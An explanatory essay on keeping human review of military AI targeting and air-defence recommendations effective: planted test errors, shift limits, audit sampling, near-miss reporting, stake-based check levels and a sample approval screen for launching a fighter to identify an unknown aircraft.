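A commander can plant errors to find out whether reviewers catch them. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a headquarters, software could add false targets to a list, such as a clinic labelled as a command post. Those running the test know which targets are false, so they can measure how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors also break up the long runs of correct advice that lead people to stop checking.

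Measuring an officer's catch rate with planted errors takes many reviews. If an officer catches 15 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 90 per cent. Catching 75 of 100 narrows the range to about 65 to 83 per cent, but 100 reviews at 84 seconds each take two hours and 20 minutes. The planted errors must also resemble the software's real ones, or the score will be a poor guide to how many real errors the officer would catch.

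Planting false targets among live aircraft would be reckless, because an officer might dismiss a real attacker as a test or neglect it while dealing with a false one. Exercises and planned target lists are safer places to plant them, provided that the software blocks any action on a false target and, right after the decision, reveals that it was planted.

A limit on approvals per shift addresses fatigue and boredom. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that people can't concentrate on a job that is mostly doing nothing, and that their skills fade. Rotating reviewers through work identifying targets themselves might slow both effects. An officer who spends 84 seconds on each track could process 42 in an hour without a pause, but that doesn't show the workload is safe. A commander could plant errors to find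 out when reviewers start to catch fewer of them, and set the limit below that point. In air defence, where the enemy decides how many aircraft arrive, a second officer should step in when the first reaches the limit.

Records of refusals and overrides are useful if the same information is recorded for approvals. Software can automatically save what was on the screen, how long the officer looked at it and which sources they opened. Another reviewer should later examine a random sample of approvals, because records of refusals alone omit the wrong recommendations the officer approved.

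Units need to report near misses too. If an officer refuses to fire on an airliner that the software labelled hostile, there may be no investigation because nobody was hurt, but the same software could repeat the mistake at another base the next day. CSET suggests a "responsible AI officer" in each unit to document system flaws and user errors and report them upwards, much as units already report accidents. Someone also has to act on those reports. The transponder system that failed in 2003 had already performed badly in many exercises.

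### When a check costs lives

Requiring a person to act can cause accidents. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles the launch more safely. In air defence, a missile may arrive while the officer is still on the telephone.

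Rough arithmetic can help a commander decide which checks to require. Suppose 2 per cent of recommendations to fire are aimed at airliners with 150 people on board, and a 40-second check catches 60 per cent of these mistakes. The check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × 150 = 1.8 lives per recommendation. If the delay gives a real attacker an extra 1 per cent chance of killing 50 people at the base, the average loss is about 0.5 lives per recommendation, so the check is worth making.

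For a supersonic missile seconds from a ship, the same check would be absurd. (These figures are invented, and the calculation only helps to choose procedures. It doesn't remove the legal duty to do what is feasible to verify each target.)

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. The figure is based partly on a study of drivers, who gained little awareness of a traffic scene in under three seconds and kept improving up to about seven. The group presents five seconds as a lower bound. The officer at the base couldn't finish reading the recommendation in that time, so a law that required only five seconds would protect very little.

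Checks can instead vary with the stakes and the time available:

| Decision | Time available | A check that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a fighter to look | 84 seconds | A first judgement, the age of the data and a call to civilian controllers |
| Fire at an unidentified aircraft | Several minutes while the fighter flies | An independent source and a second person |
| Stop a supersonic missile | Under five seconds | None at the time; a commander decides beforehand where and when automatic fire is allowed |
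| Strike a building on a planned list | Hours or days | New imagery from outside the target database, and a different reviewer on the day |

The commander should set these levels before the shift. An officer who is allowed to relax the checks whenever time feels short will probably do so when the pressure is greatest.

### An approval screen for the aircraft near the base

Suppose it is peacetime and the status is weapons hold. The officer has spent 14 seconds reading the track and entering "unknown" as a provisional identity. The software now reveals its recommendation:

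```
TRACK 0417                                 70 seconds to decide
If you do nothing: the fighter stays on the ground

IDENTITY      Unknown    set by identification officer, 10 s ago
YOUR VIEW     Unknown    entered before the advice appeared
SOFTWARE      Suspect    of its last 200 "suspect" tracks here,
                         188 were civilian
                         known weakness: aircraft with dead radios

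EVIDENCE                                   SOURCE            AGE
117 km away, closing at 720 km/h           base radar        2 s
No answer to radio calls                   radio operator    8 s
No clear match in flight plans             civil list        6 min
Civilian controllers                       NOT YET ASKED     [CALL]

ADVICE        Launch one fighter to look
RULE          Identify unknown aircraft near defended airspace
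AUTHORITY     You may approve this launch
NOT INCLUDED  Permission to fire

[ LAUNCH ]         [ WAIT 20 SECONDS ]         [ REFUSE ]
Waiting 20 s past the deadline moves the meeting point
from 24 km to 22 km from the base
```

The reliability record counts what past "suspect" aircraft turned out to be, so the officer can see that most were civilian. The display also shows the age of each piece of evidence, which makes it easy to notice that the flight-plan list is old. It includes a button for calling controllers because they are the only independent source not yet consulted.

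"Wait" may be the most useful option. The 84-second deadline exists because a commander wanted the fighter to meet the aircraft at least 24 kilometres from the base. If the officer orders the launch *t* minutes after detection, they meet (5 − *t*) / 0.15 kilometres from the base. Launching at 84 seconds, or 1.4 minutes, gives 24 kilometres, and waiting another 20 seconds reduces that to just under 22. An officer waiting for a controller to answer might gladly accept the shorter distance, but only if the commander has allowed it and the screen shows how much distance the delay would lose.

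Each of the three buttons takes one click and requires a short reason. If the officer launches the fighter and its pilot later asks to fire, a new screen opens with a different rule, a different authority and new evidence.
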